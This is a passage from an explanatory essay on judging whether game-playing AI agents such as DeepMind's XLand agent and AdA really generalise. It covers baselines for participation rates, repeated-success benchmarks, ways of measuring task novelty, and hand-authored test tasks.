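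To see how much the baseline matters, suppose a random policy participates in 60 per cent of the tasks and the trained agent in 95 per cent. The random policy leaves 40 per cent of the tasks without reward, and the agent gains 35 of those 40 points:

(95 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.875

The agent has gained 87.5 per cent of what was left to gain. If the missing 5 per cent of tasks really are impossible, only 35 points were available and the agent gained all of them. The same calculation for XLand's three participation rates, with different invented baselines, gives:

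| Random policy participates in | Share gained at 84% | Share gained at 91% | Share gained at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of tasks | 82% | 90% | 94% |
| 60% of tasks | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 80% of tasks | 20% | 55% | 75% |

The three participation rates alone don't show how much the agent in the 84 per cent experiment had learned, because that depends on the baseline. If the baseline was 10 per cent, the agent had already learned most of what there was to learn. If it was 80 per cent, the agent had learned little, and most of the progress came later.

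The calculation assumes that the agent scores on every task where the random policy does. This may be false, since an agent that heads straight for the wrong object can miss a reward that random actions would have found. Comparing their scores task by task would reveal any such cases.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Participation counts a task if the agent scores on it even once. Some recent benchmarks instead give credit only for success that the agent can repeat. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of succeeding in all n attempts is q^n. With q = 0.8 and three attempts, an agent has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once but only a 51 per cent chance of succeeding every time.

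*LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter standard to general-purpose agents built on language models. Each agent controls a simulated robot arm through small movements of its gripper. It chooses which camera images and sensor readings to inspect, and can write its own programs to process them. The main test has 30 tasks. Ten mainly require the agent to identify the right object, ten test a single physical operation such as opening a drawer, and ten combine several stages.

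Every agent attempts each task three times, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. The objects start in the same positions and the simulator uses the same seed each time, so differences between attempts reflect variation in the agent's own behaviour. For the first two groups, a task counts only if the agent completes it in all three attempts:

stable success rate = share of tasks with y1 × y2 × y3 = 1

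Here y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so one failure makes the product zero. For tasks with several stages, the score is the lowest number of stages completed in any attempt, divided by the total number of stages. An agent that completes five, three and four of eight stages in three attempts scores 3/8.

Diao and colleagues also publish the number of successes on each task, which makes it possible to compare the two standards on the same attempts. For the 20 tasks in the first two groups, the counts give:

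| Agent | At least one success | Average over all attempts | Three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 92% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90% | 73% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85% | 63% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 80% | 52% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% | 43% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65% | 23% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 13 of the 20 tasks at least once and none of them three times. It is about two thirds as good as GPT-6 Astra by the first column, but by the last it can't do any of the tasks reliably. Even the first column is a stricter measure than participation in XLand, because it counts only tasks the agent completed in full.

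*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) found a similar gap on questions that are easy for most people, such as one asking for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark has 544 questions, some with images, in 136 families of four closely related versions. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 language models and measured whether they stayed correct across repeated attempts and across the versions in a family.

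The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. On a lenient measure, which counted a family as solved if the model succeeded within four tries, all five scored 100 per cent. On a strict measure, which required the model to be consistently right, they averaged 86 per cent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4. Across 12 representative models from three companies, scores ranged from 98.5 to 100 per cent on the lenient measure and from 18.6 to 92.4 on the strict one. The lenient measure, which is closer to participation, barely separated the weakest of these models from the strongest.

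These percentages do not estimate how reliable the models are on everyday questions, because the benchmark was built from questions that models had failed. The researchers built each family of questions from a seed question, which they included only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary reader. This selection makes the models look worse, whereas XLand's claim of 100 per cent makes its agent look better by leaving out tasks that it failed. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong, so the selection continues.

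A strict version of participation in XLand could treat the seven co-players as the versions in a family and count a game only if the agent scored in every episode with all of them. Another option would be to raise the threshold from one rewarded step to, say, 90, which would exclude an agent that merely ran past the sphere. Both changes would still require a baseline, because a goal that is satisfied from the start may stay satisfied in every episode if nobody interferes.

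### What a participation rate supports

An agent that scores once on a task may have been lucky, but one that never scores in many episodes of a solvable task lacks something the task requires. The XLand result is therefore most useful as an upper limit on how often the agent fails completely. The agent scored on all of the roughly 1,590 world-game pairs that remain after the exclusions. If these were a random sample, one could be 95 per cent confident that it fails completely on fewer than about 0.2 per cent of games of this kind (3 divided by 1,590). The limit applies only to games built by the same procedure and subject to the same exclusions.

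The percentile curve provides the evidence that the final agent does more than score a stray point. Its 10th percentile is high, which already shows that the agent participates in about 90 per cent of the test games. The agent scored nothing on about 5 per cent. Participation therefore adds only the information that the agent scored at least one point on the remaining 5 per cent, or some 84 world-game pairs.

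## Measuring how far held-out games lie from training games

An agent could earn the same percentile curve and participation rate on games that closely resemble its training games as on games that require something new. To interpret these scores, an evaluator also needs to estimate how far the held-out games lie from the training games.

### Four kinds of novelty

A held-out task can be new in at least four ways.

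| Kind of novelty | Example in XLand |
|---|---|
| A new sample from the same generator | "Hold the yellow sphere", a practised goal, in a newly generated arena |
| A recombination of familiar parts | "Hold the yellow sphere and see the black cube", when training included both predicates but never together |
| A value beyond the training range | A goal with five options, when no training goal had more than three |
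| A new kind of part or rule | "Be near the black slab", when no training goal mentioned a slab |

The last two examples would be easy to test. The table that gives the agent's network its goal seems to have room for six options, so it could accept five. XLand's arenas contain slabs that the agent can pick up, but none of the 212 predicates refers to them. An agent given the slab goal would be familiar with the object and the relation but would have no way of knowing what the code for "slab" meant.

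Kirk and colleagues draw similar distinctions for environments with individually controllable settings, which they call factors. Suppose the factors are arena size and number of objects, and the training tasks are small arenas with few objects and large arenas with many. Testing on another small arena with few objects is interpolation. Testing on a small arena with many objects is combinatorial interpolation, because both values occurred in training but never together. Testing on an arena larger than any in training is extrapolation, and the test gets harder with each additional factor that goes beyond its training range.

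They also borrow two terms from research on language. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules, and productivity is the ability to handle longer combinations than any in training. For a robot that stacks blocks, systematicity might mean building a new arrangement, and productivity might mean building a taller tower. In XLand, a new pair of predicates tests systematicity, and a goal with five options tests productivity.

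How hard recombination is depends on how freely the parts varied in training. Kirk and colleagues point out that if two factors always changed together, the agent could not learn that they vary independently. XLand's generator mixes relations, colours and shapes freely, so the agent gets plenty of evidence that they are separate. A harder test would use "hold" only with spheres and "near" only with cubes during training, then ask the agent to hold a cube.

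Kirk and colleagues criticise evaluations that train on everything a generator produces except some randomly chosen levels. They think such a test shows little more than that the agent has not memorised the training levels, though they still prefer it to testing on those levels. Their criticism concerns environments where the researcher controls only a random seed. XLand offers much more control, but its main test set is built in much the same way, since the training generator could produce almost anything except the held-out games and worlds.

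### Why interpolation is hard to define

The word "interpolation" suggests that the training tasks mark out a region and that each test task falls inside or outside it. Mathematicians usually define this region as the convex hull. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this definition is a poor guide to how well a model generalises, because with high-dimensional data almost every new point falls outside the hull. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. A new point will probably fall inside the hull of the existing ones only if their number exceeds about

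2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions, this is about 10^13 points. XLand's final agent saw 2 × 10^11 images during its own generation of training. Each image has 72 × 96 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 20,736 numbers. The formula is only a rough guide because real images are not spread evenly through a ball. Still, by this definition, nearly every image the agent sees at test time probably counts as extrapolation, even in a game it has trained on.

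Running the images through a trained image-recognition network first doesn't solve the problem. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers that such a network computes for each picture and kept a random selection of them. With 10 numbers per picture, 90 per cent of the ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 numbers, 26 per cent did, and with 30, only 1 per cent.

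A reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), objects that images only look high-dimensional, because most arrangements of coloured pixels are noise and meaningful images lie on a much smaller surface within the space of all arrangements. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They generated points along a single curve that bends through many dimensions. One number was enough to locate each point, yet the amount of data needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially. That amount depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, which can be high even for a single curve.

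The claim about the hull is right, but the reply's definition of interpolation is closer to what people usually mean. If someone has seen an object from the left and from the right, a view from the front seems to lie between the two, whether or not it falls inside the hull of the pixel values.

The hull seems even less useful for XLand's goals. Balestriero and colleagues mention that no corner of a cube, in any number of dimensions, lies inside the hull of the other corners. Writing each XLand goal as a list of zeros and ones makes it such a corner, so a new goal counts as extrapolation even if the agent has trained on every other goal in the task space. The hull therefore cannot distinguish a new pair of familiar predicates from a relation the agent has never encountered.

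It makes more sense to use the generator's own settings as the axes, as Kirk and colleagues do. Arena size, the number of options and episode length all have a natural order, so an evaluator can tell whether a game lies beyond the training range. Colours and shapes have no natural order, so an evaluator can only check whether a colour, or a combination of colours and shapes, occurred in training.

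### How much of a held-out goal is familiar

XLand's training and test games share the same 212 predicates, four relations and physics, and Stooke and colleagues generated them in nearly the same way. They don't publish how often each part occurred in training, so the figures below are estimates based on two assumptions: that the agent's goals in the 700,000 training games were spread evenly over the nine sizes (one to three options with one to three predicates each), and that all predicates and their negations were equally common.

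| Part of the agent's own goal | Number possible | Expected occurrences in training |
|---|---|---|
| One predicate or negation, anywhere in the goal | 424 | about 6,600 each |
| One predicate or negation as the entire goal | 424 | about 180 each |
| Two predicates in the same option | about 89,000 | about 20 each |
| Three predicates in the same option | about 12.5 million | about 0.04 each |

On these assumptions, the agent would have practised every predicate and nearly every pair of predicates, but would never have encountered about 96 per cent of the possible sets of three. A held-out goal with three predicates in an option therefore usually combines predicates that the agent has seen in pairs but not all together.

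The estimate for single-predicate goals doesn't depend much on the assumption about sizes. If the generator picks evenly among the 424 possibilities, the expected number that never appear in N such games is

424 × e^(−N/424)

With N = 4,500, this is about 0.01. So all 424 single-predicate goals would very probably have appeared in training, even if the agent had such a goal in fewer than 1% of training games.

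The filter that selected training tasks by difficulty is a bigger source of error. It would tend to reject a goal such as the opponent not holding the black pyramid, because random actions would usually earn a lot of reward. It would also tend to reject a goal that requires the opponent to hold something, because the agent could not reliably do better than random actions. Some of the 424 may have rarely or never appeared in training as complete goals. These would mostly be goals that require no action or that the agent cannot influence, so counting them overstates how much their absence matters.

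### XLand's distance between goals

Stooke and colleagues define a distance that could, in principle, turn such comparisons into a number. For two goals, one lists every possible combination of true and false predicates and finds the share in which exactly one of the goals gives reward:

distance = combinations that reward exactly one of the two goals / all possible combinations

The distance between two goals is 0 if they always give reward together and 1 if they never agree. The distance between two games is the distance between each player's goals in the two games, averaged over the players.

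Adding a third predicate, r, to the goal "p and q" gives the goal "p and q and r". If all eight combinations of p, q and r are possible, the two goals disagree in only one, where p and q are true and r is false, so the distance between them is 1/8, or 0.125.

Now take two goals that each require three predicates and have none in common. Each gives reward in 1/8 of the combinations. The share in which the first gives reward and the second doesn't is 1/8 × 7/8, and the reverse case has the same share, so the distance is

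2 × 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.22

Two goals without a single predicate in common are thus only 0.22 apart on a scale that runs to 1. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Goals compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| "Be near the yellow sphere" and "do not be near the yellow sphere" | 1 |
| "Be near the yellow sphere" and "be near the purple sphere" | 0.5 |
| Two unrelated goals with two predicates each | 0.375 |
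| Two unrelated goals with three predicates each | 0.22 |
| A two-predicate goal and the same goal with a third predicate added | 0.125 |

The distance between unrelated goals shrinks as the goals get more demanding, because both give no reward in most combinations and the measure counts this as agreement. If XLand allowed options with ten predicates, two unrelated goals of this kind would be only 0.002 apart. A small distance can therefore mean that two goals have a lot in common or just that both are rarely satisfied.

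The measure is also a poor guide to whether two goals require different behaviour. Suppose the agent's goal is to hold the purple sphere while standing near the yellow one. Adding "the opponent is not holding the black cube" moves the goal by 0.125, and the agent can usually behave as before. Adding "the yellow sphere is on the white floor" also moves it by 0.125, but if the white floor is at the top of a hill, the agent has to carry the yellow sphere up there first.

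A large distance can be just as misleading. Going to the purple sphere takes the same skill as going to the yellow one, yet the two goals are 0.5 apart. XLand's own exclusion rule treats recoloured games as copies, which reflects their similarity better than the distance does.

Another problem is that the measure gives every combination of predicates the same weight, however hard it is to bring about. Stooke and colleagues give the example of a goal that requires the black and yellow cubes each to be near the purple cube but not near each other. One of the eight true-or-false combinations of these three predicates satisfies the goal, so it looks no rarer than any other goal with three predicates. But in the simulated world, only a tiny share of cube arrangements satisfy it, such as a line with the purple cube in the middle. The calculation also leaves out the arena and the co-player's skill.

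Stooke and colleagues introduced the distance to show that the space of games is smooth, meaning that small changes to a game have limited effects on some of its properties. They prove, for example, that the share of combinations in which no player gets a reward differs between two games by at most the distance between them. This is useful when a program searches for games with particular properties. But the guarantee concerns the logic of the rewards, so determining whether an agent has faced a new challenge requires a different measure.

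### Looking for the nearest training game

Even an imperfect distance is more useful than a count of possible games, provided that the evaluator has something to compare it with. A nearest-neighbour check for XLand could work as follows:

1. Compare each test game with every training game and record the smallest distance. Try all 216 recolourings of the test game, so that a change of colour does not make it look new.
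2. Do the same using only the agent's own goal, because the agent never sees the other players' goals.
3. Draw a fresh set of games from the training generator and repeat both calculations for them.
4. Compare the two sets of distances.

The fresh sample is necessary because the distances mean little on their own. A typical distance of 0.1 between a test game and its nearest training game might seem close or far, depending on how demanding the goals are. If fresh samples from the generator are also typically 0.1 from their nearest training game, the test games are no more unusual than another batch of training games would be.

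Checking 1,678 test games against 700,000 training games requires about 250 billion comparisons. This is a small amount of work compared with training the agents, because two games with six predicates each have at most 4,096 combinations to go through.

Stooke and colleagues use their distance to map the game space and show that it is smooth, but they don't report how far the test games are from the nearest training games. A rough estimate suggests that many would have close neighbours. Under the assumptions used for the coverage table, a test goal with one option and three predicates shares two of those predicates with about ten one-option training goals, each 0.125 away. Distances for the fresh sample would probably be almost the same as for the test set, since the same methods produced both.

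An indirect check is the generalisation gap, which Kirk and colleagues define as the average score on the training tasks minus the average score on the test tasks. A large gap would show that the test games are harder for the agent than the training games. A gap near zero is ambiguous, because the agent may generalise very well, the test games may be very similar to the training games, or the agent may be equally bad at both. Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy would have a gap of about zero. XLand's difficulty filter further complicates the comparison, because it removes easy tasks from training but not from the test set. The published results all come from held-out tasks, so the gap cannot be calculated from them.

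Measuring distance by behaviour would require running agents. One could train a specialist on the training game nearest to a test game, run it on the test game, and measure what share of the general agent's reward it earned. A high share would show that the two games call for much the same behaviour, however different their stated goals are. Doing this for all 1,678 pairs would take too much compute, but it would be feasible for a few dozen, including the games that researchers like to present as examples.

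### How new was hide and seek?

In their introduction, Stooke and colleagues name hide and seek and capture the flag among tasks that "lie far outside" the agent's training distributions. The researchers kept hide and seek out of training, but that alone doesn't show how far it lay from the training games.

The agents had practised the seeker's goal, to see the opponent, in games where the opponent had a goal other than hiding. Agents never see their opponent's goal, so the seeker's instructions are the same in hide and seek as in those games. The seeker could discover the difference only by watching how the opponent moved.

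An opponent that avoids being seen may not have been new to the agent either. Training co-players also received goals, and the generator could give them the goal "the opponent does not see me" while the agent had a different task. The structure of hide and seek, in which one player wants a statement to be true and the other wants it to be false, was familiar as well. XLand's procedure for generating competitive games can produce this structure by copying a player's option and negating it. So the agent had probably played many games in which, say, it wanted a cube on a certain floor and the opponent wanted the cube anywhere else.

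Hide and seek is probably not far outside the training distribution, because the generator might well have produced it without the exclusion rule. There are 424 games in which one player wants a single predicate or negation and the other wants its opposite. If every combination of predicates is possible, these are the only fully competitive two-player games with one predicate per goal. If a ninth of the 700,000 training games, or about 78,000, had one predicate per goal, and only 1 per cent of those were fully competitive, each of the 424 would appear 1.8 times on average. The chance of meeting hide and seek as the seeker would then be about 84 per cent.

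The rule also left close relatives of the game in the training distribution. For example, the seeker's goal could be to see the opponent while standing near the black cube. Adding one predicate to one player's goal, either as a further requirement or as an alternative option, gives 1,688 such variants, all at a distance of 0.125 from the original. (The changed goal moves by 0.25 and the other by 0, and the distance between the games is the average.)

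The hider's role may have been newer to the agent than the seeker's. A co-player that is busy with something else won't see the agent most of the time, and random actions would earn plenty of reward. The difficulty filter would probably reject most such tasks, so the agent may have had little practice at hiding from a co-player that was looking for it. This is an inference from how the filter works, but if it is correct, the agent's performance as a hider is better evidence of generalisation than its performance as a seeker.

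Stooke and colleagues tested both roles with 13 versions of the final-generation agent, saved every 10 billion steps during training. They had every version play against every version, including itself, on 1,000 worlds for each of the 169 pairings. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, but progress alternated between the roles. At first, the best hiders came from later and later in training while the earliest version remained the strongest seeker. Later, the seekers improved.

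In ordinary hide and seek training, an arms race would explain this pattern. But these versions had never trained on the game or against each other. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the improvements came from skills learned elsewhere in the task space, which is hard to dispute. The experiment is good evidence that practice on other XLand games makes an agent better at a game it has never played, but weak evidence that the agent can deal with a new kind of demand.

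Capture the flag is similar. In one version, the agent has to get the purple cube and the black cube onto the blue floor while the opponent tries to get them onto the grey floor. The researchers excluded the complete game from training and designed the arena by hand, but the estimates above imply that the agent had been given goals of the form "these two cubes on this floor" more than ten times in training.

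The phrase "far outside" is easier to defend for some other hand-authored tasks, such as those in arenas without ramps, which the training generator could not produce. Stooke and colleagues are more careful when they introduce the hand-authored set, describing many of the tasks as either out of distribution or extremely rare. The difference matters because rarity is a poor sign of novelty in a space of 10^37 games, where any particular large game is extremely rare, including every large game in the training set.

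### Fixed physics and the value of recombination

Soon after DeepMind published its work on XLand, one critic objected in an online discussion that the laws of physics there never change, so the agent can generalize only across geometry and goals. The goals are also limited, because they combine fixed statements with "and", "or" and "not". The critic argued that learning new physics without practice would have been far more impressive.

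Another participant replied that humans and all their ancestors also evolved under a single set of physical laws. Nobody says people lack general intelligence because they have never had to cope with a different kind of gravity, so it seems unfair to demand that an agent cope with one.

The critic answered that the question was which parts of the test tasks were new and which the agent had already met countless times in training. Physics that stays the same doesn't make a test more novel, whatever one thinks about humans. The critic added that people do learn a great deal about how the world works within their lifetimes, as a Bronze Age smith learned things about metals that no one inherits.

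The critic's answer correctly describes what the XLand scores measure. Someone who has learned to carry a sphere up a ramp in one arena already knows how spheres and ramps behave in the next. But the reply is right that an agent can be useful without mastering new physics. A robot that could carry out any household task under ordinary gravity would be remarkable, even though all its tests would share the same physics.

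The objection also leaves out the co-players, which did vary and which, for the agent, are part of how the world reacts to its actions. Possibly for this reason, Kirk and colleagues list XLand among the few environments that vary the dynamics as well as the goals, starting conditions and observations. The later AdA environment goes further, because hidden production rules determine what happens when certain objects meet. An agent therefore has to discover part of the dynamics in each new task, although every rule comes from a fixed set of types.

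Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, suggested in the Alignment Newsletter that, as a first approximation, an agent will cope with new values of a feature if that feature varied widely in training, and otherwise won't. For example, an agent that has only ever gone to yellow pyramids can get by with a routine for yellow pyramids, but if the pyramids came in many colours, it has to learn something that works for colours in general.

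The rule explains why XLand's agent handles new combinations of predicates so well and predicts where it should fail. Shah expected it to fail on goals that the predicates cannot express, such as moving all the pyramids near each other, and in environments that do not look very similar to XLand. On this view, the agent has learned general strategies for a specific class of games rather than general problem-solving. Shah nevertheless called the research impressive and thought the same techniques might produce useful agents if applied to broader and more realistic tasks.

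It is unclear, however, what counts as "similar". One participant in the online discussion was most impressed by the agent's habit of moving relevant objects around until it recognised a success and then stopping. That strategy isn't tied to any predicate, and the participant expected such strategies to carry over to other physical environments with further training. Under Shah's rule, they would not carry over easily. Further training on XLand's hand-authored tasks cannot show which view is right, because those tasks use the same physics, controls and goal format.

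Recombination can also be hard. A network that has seen all the parts of a problem can still fail on a new combination of them. The Alignment Newsletter describes an example from Alethea Power and colleagues, who trained small networks on arithmetic with 97 numbers. In one task, the network adds two of the numbers and gives the remainder after division by 97. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible problems. The researchers trained on some of them and tested on the rest, so a test problem was typically a new pair of familiar numbers.

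The networks learned the training problems after about 1,000 updates but were still very bad at the test problems. When training continued for up to a million updates, they often went quite suddenly from guessing to getting every test problem right. They never did this with the more complicated formula x³ + xy² + y, even when the training set contained 95 per cent of all problems and the test problems were, by any measure of distance, extremely close to the training problems.

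So the XLand agent's success with new combinations was not guaranteed. AdA's results with smaller and larger training pools also suggest this. Recombination is also most of what we need for many practical purposes. A household robot asked to put the blue cup on the top shelf has to combine a known object, a known action and a known place. The XLand result supports the claim that an agent can recombine known elements within XLand, and describing it that way would have been clearer.

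### Novelty for language-model agents

Determining what is new to an agent is much harder when the agent is built on a language model. XLand's developers know every goal their agent trained on, but a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone trains it as an agent, and outsiders usually cannot search that text. "Held out" then often means only that the tasks were missing from the last stage of training.

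This affects how to interpret results such as those of Qwen-AgentWorld in 2026, where a model given extra training only on computer-terminal data also improved in three other domains. Those domains differ in kind from the extra training data, a larger gap than any in XLand's generated test set. But the model had presumably read a lot about them beforehand. The extra training may have taught it something general about how environments respond to actions, or it may have made existing knowledge easier to use. Comparing it with a model whose earlier training data left out one of the domains would help separate these explanations, but training that model would be expensive.

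Evaluators can still control the novelty of tasks they generate themselves. Agent-World, also from 2026, produces practice tasks of adjustable difficulty, so evaluators could train an agent up to one level and test it above that level. The test tasks would then be outside the training range, at least for the last stage of training. A generator with separate settings for tools, data and goals would also let evaluators withhold particular combinations from training, as in the example of an agent that has held only spheres and must now hold a cube.

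Even the strongest models can struggle with closely related versions of a question. On Humanity's First Exam, the scores of the five best models dropped when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and four similar versions of each question. Some of that drop comes from variation between tries, so it does not isolate the effect of changing the question. Giving a model the same number of tries on one version as on several would isolate that effect and show whether questions that seem nearly identical to people are also nearly identical for the model.

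## Testing with tasks the generator cannot produce

A generated test set contains only tasks that its generator can produce. If the generator never builds a pit that players can't climb out of, testing in more of its arenas won't show what an agent does at the edge of one. Evaluators therefore add tasks from outside the generator, usually designed by hand. These tasks are also easier to interpret. "Lead the other player to the red floor" describes a recognisable ability, whereas few readers could name the ability tested by a random combination of six predicates.

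### Designing a task from outside

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether XLand's agent can build its own way up to a ledge. The evaluator should:

1. Change one thing. The goal can be to stand near the purple pyramid, which the agent has practised, with the usual objects and controls. Only the ramp is missing.
2. Confirm that the generator could not have made the task. The surest way is to find the rule in its code that prevents it. Sampling gives weaker evidence. If a million generated tasks contain no such case, the true rate is probably below three in a million, but at that rate about ten of the final agent's 3.4 million training tasks could still have contained one.
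3. Include a solvable control. The same arena with a ramp shows whether the agent can find the pyramid at all. A person should also solve the version without a ramp, using the agent's own controls, to prove that it is possible.
4. Fix the list of tasks, the number of episodes and the definition of success before any agent plays. Otherwise it is easy to keep the tasks that make a good story and drop the rest.

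It is hard to change only one feature of a task. Two of the hand-authored tasks in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* use the same arena, where the agent, AdA, sees a yellow cube and a black cube, then loses sight of both and has to choose a path. With few trials, AdA did worse when the goal was the yellow cube. The two tasks seem to differ only in the goal's colour, but the yellow cube is always on the right and the black one on the left, so AdA's developers can't tell whether the agent prefers black cubes or left turns. A third task with the cubes swapped would distinguish between these explanations.

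A group of four AdA tasks avoids this problem. All four have the same layout, goal and number of hidden rules, so they look identical at the start, and any difference in score must come from the rules. One requires a single rule, another requires three in a row, and a third contains two dead ends. In the fourth, the agent has to destroy a black sphere before it creates the goal object.

### XLand's 42 hand-authored tasks

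Stooke and colleagues designed 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. For each task they publish a short description and whether the agent ever reached a rewarding state. It did so on 36 tasks and never on the other six. The tasks can be sorted by what seems to be their main novelty:

| Main novelty | Tasks | Scored on | Never scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contest or tagging game in a hand-built arena | 25 | 25 | |
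| A search or memory problem in a hand-built arena | 5 | 4 | Find Cube With Teaser |
| A goal that both players share | 2 | 2 | |
| A sphere that rolls down a large slope | 3 | 3 | |
| Terrain with a missing ramp or a gap | 3 | 1 | Tool Use Climb 1, Tool Use Gap 2 |
| A co-player that the agent must lead or herd | 3 | 0 | Make Follow Easy, Make Follow Hard, Sheep Herder |
| A reward for staying put | 1 | 1 | |

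The sorting is approximate because most of the descriptions are only a sentence long, but they show that most of the tasks are new mainly in their arenas. The 25 contests include capture the flag, king of the hill and hide and seek, whose goals consist of familiar predicates.

Six tasks include something more clearly missing from training. In the three Tool Use tasks, it is the unusual terrain. The other three appear to have purpose-built co-players, one that follows the agent (in both Make Follow tasks) and one that tries to take whatever the agent is holding (in Solve AGI). In training, the agent met only motionless players, random players and agents from earlier generations.

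The agent scored on two of these six tasks, Solve AGI and Tool Use Gap 1, and on 34 of the other 36. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 42 tasks, the chance of at least four being in this group would be about 1 in 500. That figure overstates the evidence because the tasks were grouped after the results were known, but the failures do seem to cluster in the tasks for which training prepared the agent least.

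Some of the successes mean little. In Stay Where You Spawn, the agent is rewarded for doing nothing. In the three Stop Rolling tasks, the agent earns reward while a purple sphere is off the bottom floor and the agent isn't holding it. The sphere starts at the top of the slope, so a motionless agent would score until the sphere rolled to the bottom. Excluding these four tasks, the agent scored on 32 of the remaining 38.

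The agent's behavior with the sphere is more informative. The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and let it drop, earning a few points each time it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw it up the slope and blocked its way down. It often pinned the sphere against a wall and then scored for the rest of the episode.

### What 585 points out of 900 measures

The final agent averaged 585 points on the 42 hand-authored tasks, or 65 per cent of the upper limit of 900. Stay Where You Spawn, which rewards standing still, hardly affects this average. If all tasks count equally and the agent scored the full 900 on that task, leaving it out would lower the average only to 577. The six tasks with no reward matter more, since the average over the other 36 is about 683.

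The average score of 585 is a poor measure of how well the agent copes with unfamiliar ingredients. The agent scored on only two of the six tasks that clearly had an unfamiliar ingredient, so these tasks contributed at most 1,800 points, or 7 per cent of the total. The average is good evidence that the agent's skills carry over to arenas designed by people, but the individual failures are better evidence of where those skills end.

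### The ramp and the chasm

Stooke and colleagues describe one episode in which the agent built a ramp. Its goal was to be near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that no ramp led to, a situation the training generator could not create. The agent first walked around looking for a way up, then began throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed partly on the upper floor. The agent froze it in place with its gadget and walked up to the pyramid.

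It is unclear how much of this was intentional. The researchers suggest that the agent may have been looking for a ramp under the objects, or that it had learned to move things around when it didn't know what to do. Freezing the slab at the right moment looks more purposeful, but to judge that, one would need to know how often the agent freezes slabs that are of no use to it.

The episode seems to conflict with the agent's result on Tool Use Climb 1, one of the 42 listed tasks. That task sounds like the same problem, since the agent has to use objects to reach a target on a higher floor, but it never scored. Stooke and colleagues write that the agent fails when it needs several ramps to climb several floors. This could explain the result, but the description of Tool Use Climb 1 mentions only one higher floor. The successful episode may come from a task outside the 42, or it may have been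 a rare success. Without a success rate, it shows that the agent can build a ramp, but not whether it can do so reliably.

In the gap tasks, a chasm separates the agent from the object it has to reach. The agent should build a bridge from nearby objects, but it falls in and can't get out. None of the training worlds had a region that players could enter but not leave, so stepping off an edge had at most forced the agent to take a detour. Stooke and colleagues infer that the agent learned to act as if it could not get trapped.

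Two controls would test this explanation. In one, a bridge already spans the chasm, which would show whether the agent can otherwise reach the object. In the other, the chasm has a ramp leading out, so a fall wastes time but doesn't end the attempt. If the agent succeeded in both and failed only in the original, its main problem would be failing to avoid irreversible mistakes. If it kept climbing out by the ramp and falling back in, it would also be unable to work out that it needs a bridge.

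The agent did score on Tool Use Gap 1, where the gap is smaller. The list doesn't show whether the agent built a bridge, and one rewarded step is enough to count as scoring.

The agent's failure on Find Cube With Teaser is different because nothing in the task is obviously unlike training. The agent can see the cube but has to take an indirect route to it. It succeeded in Find Cube, which has no such view, and in Navigation With Teaser, where the target is a floor instead of a cube. Hand-authored tasks can therefore also expose weak spots in the middle of the training distribution, which the average score on a large generated test set may hide.

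### Half an hour of further training

In the Make Follow tasks, the agent must bring a co-player to a particular floor. Stooke and colleagues excluded similar generated tasks as impossible, but here the co-player follows the agent, so the agent only has to walk to that floor. The agent never succeeded. It would have had to move around and watch how the co-player reacts, and it doesn't experiment in this way. Training may have given it little reason to learn to, since the difficulty filter would tend to reject such tasks.

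The researchers then trained the agent further on a selection of the hand-authored tasks, with 100 million steps for each. This is about 111,000 episodes per task, or 0.05 per cent of the 200 billion steps in the agent's original training. They used no difficulty filter and did not tune the settings. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch for the same number of steps.

The further training raised the agent's average on the selected tasks from 39 to 77 per cent of the 900-point limit. The new agents averaged at least 9 per cent and failed completely on most of the tasks. The original agent averaged 65 per cent on all 42 tasks, so the selected tasks were harder for it than the full set.

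The retrained agent learned to lead the co-player to the floor in Make Follow Easy and scored consistently. This shows that the task can be solved with the agent's observations and controls, and that its network can produce the necessary behaviour. The original agent therefore failed because it had not learned that behaviour.

An XLand world starts the same way in every episode, so the retrained agent could have learned a fixed route that happens to end on the right floor. The result therefore does not show that the agent learned to lead other players in general. Two simple checks would be to move the floor and to test the agent on Make Follow Hard, where the floor is higher and smaller, without training it on that task.

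### AdA and human players

AdA's developers wrote 58 tasks by hand, 30 for one player and 28 for two. Most are new combinations of the production rules that AdA saw in training, but in some, habits learned in training are a disadvantage. For example, nearly all training tasks involve lifting objects, but in Push, Don't Lift, any object that the agent lifts disappears.

The developers compared AdA with 100 people on the 30 single-player tasks. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the game's mechanics. People remember earlier episodes, so each person played a given task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. The task order varied from person to person. Technical problems spoiled 3.4 per cent of the 3,000 episodes, which left about 19 players for each combination of task and number of trials. AdA played each combination 50 times.

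AdA and the human players both improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply. This supports the claim that AdA adapts to a new set of rules about as quickly as people do. However, AdA had practised far more, since its 100 billion training steps correspond to about 420 years of play at 7.5 steps per second. The human players had 23 practice tasks and their life experience.

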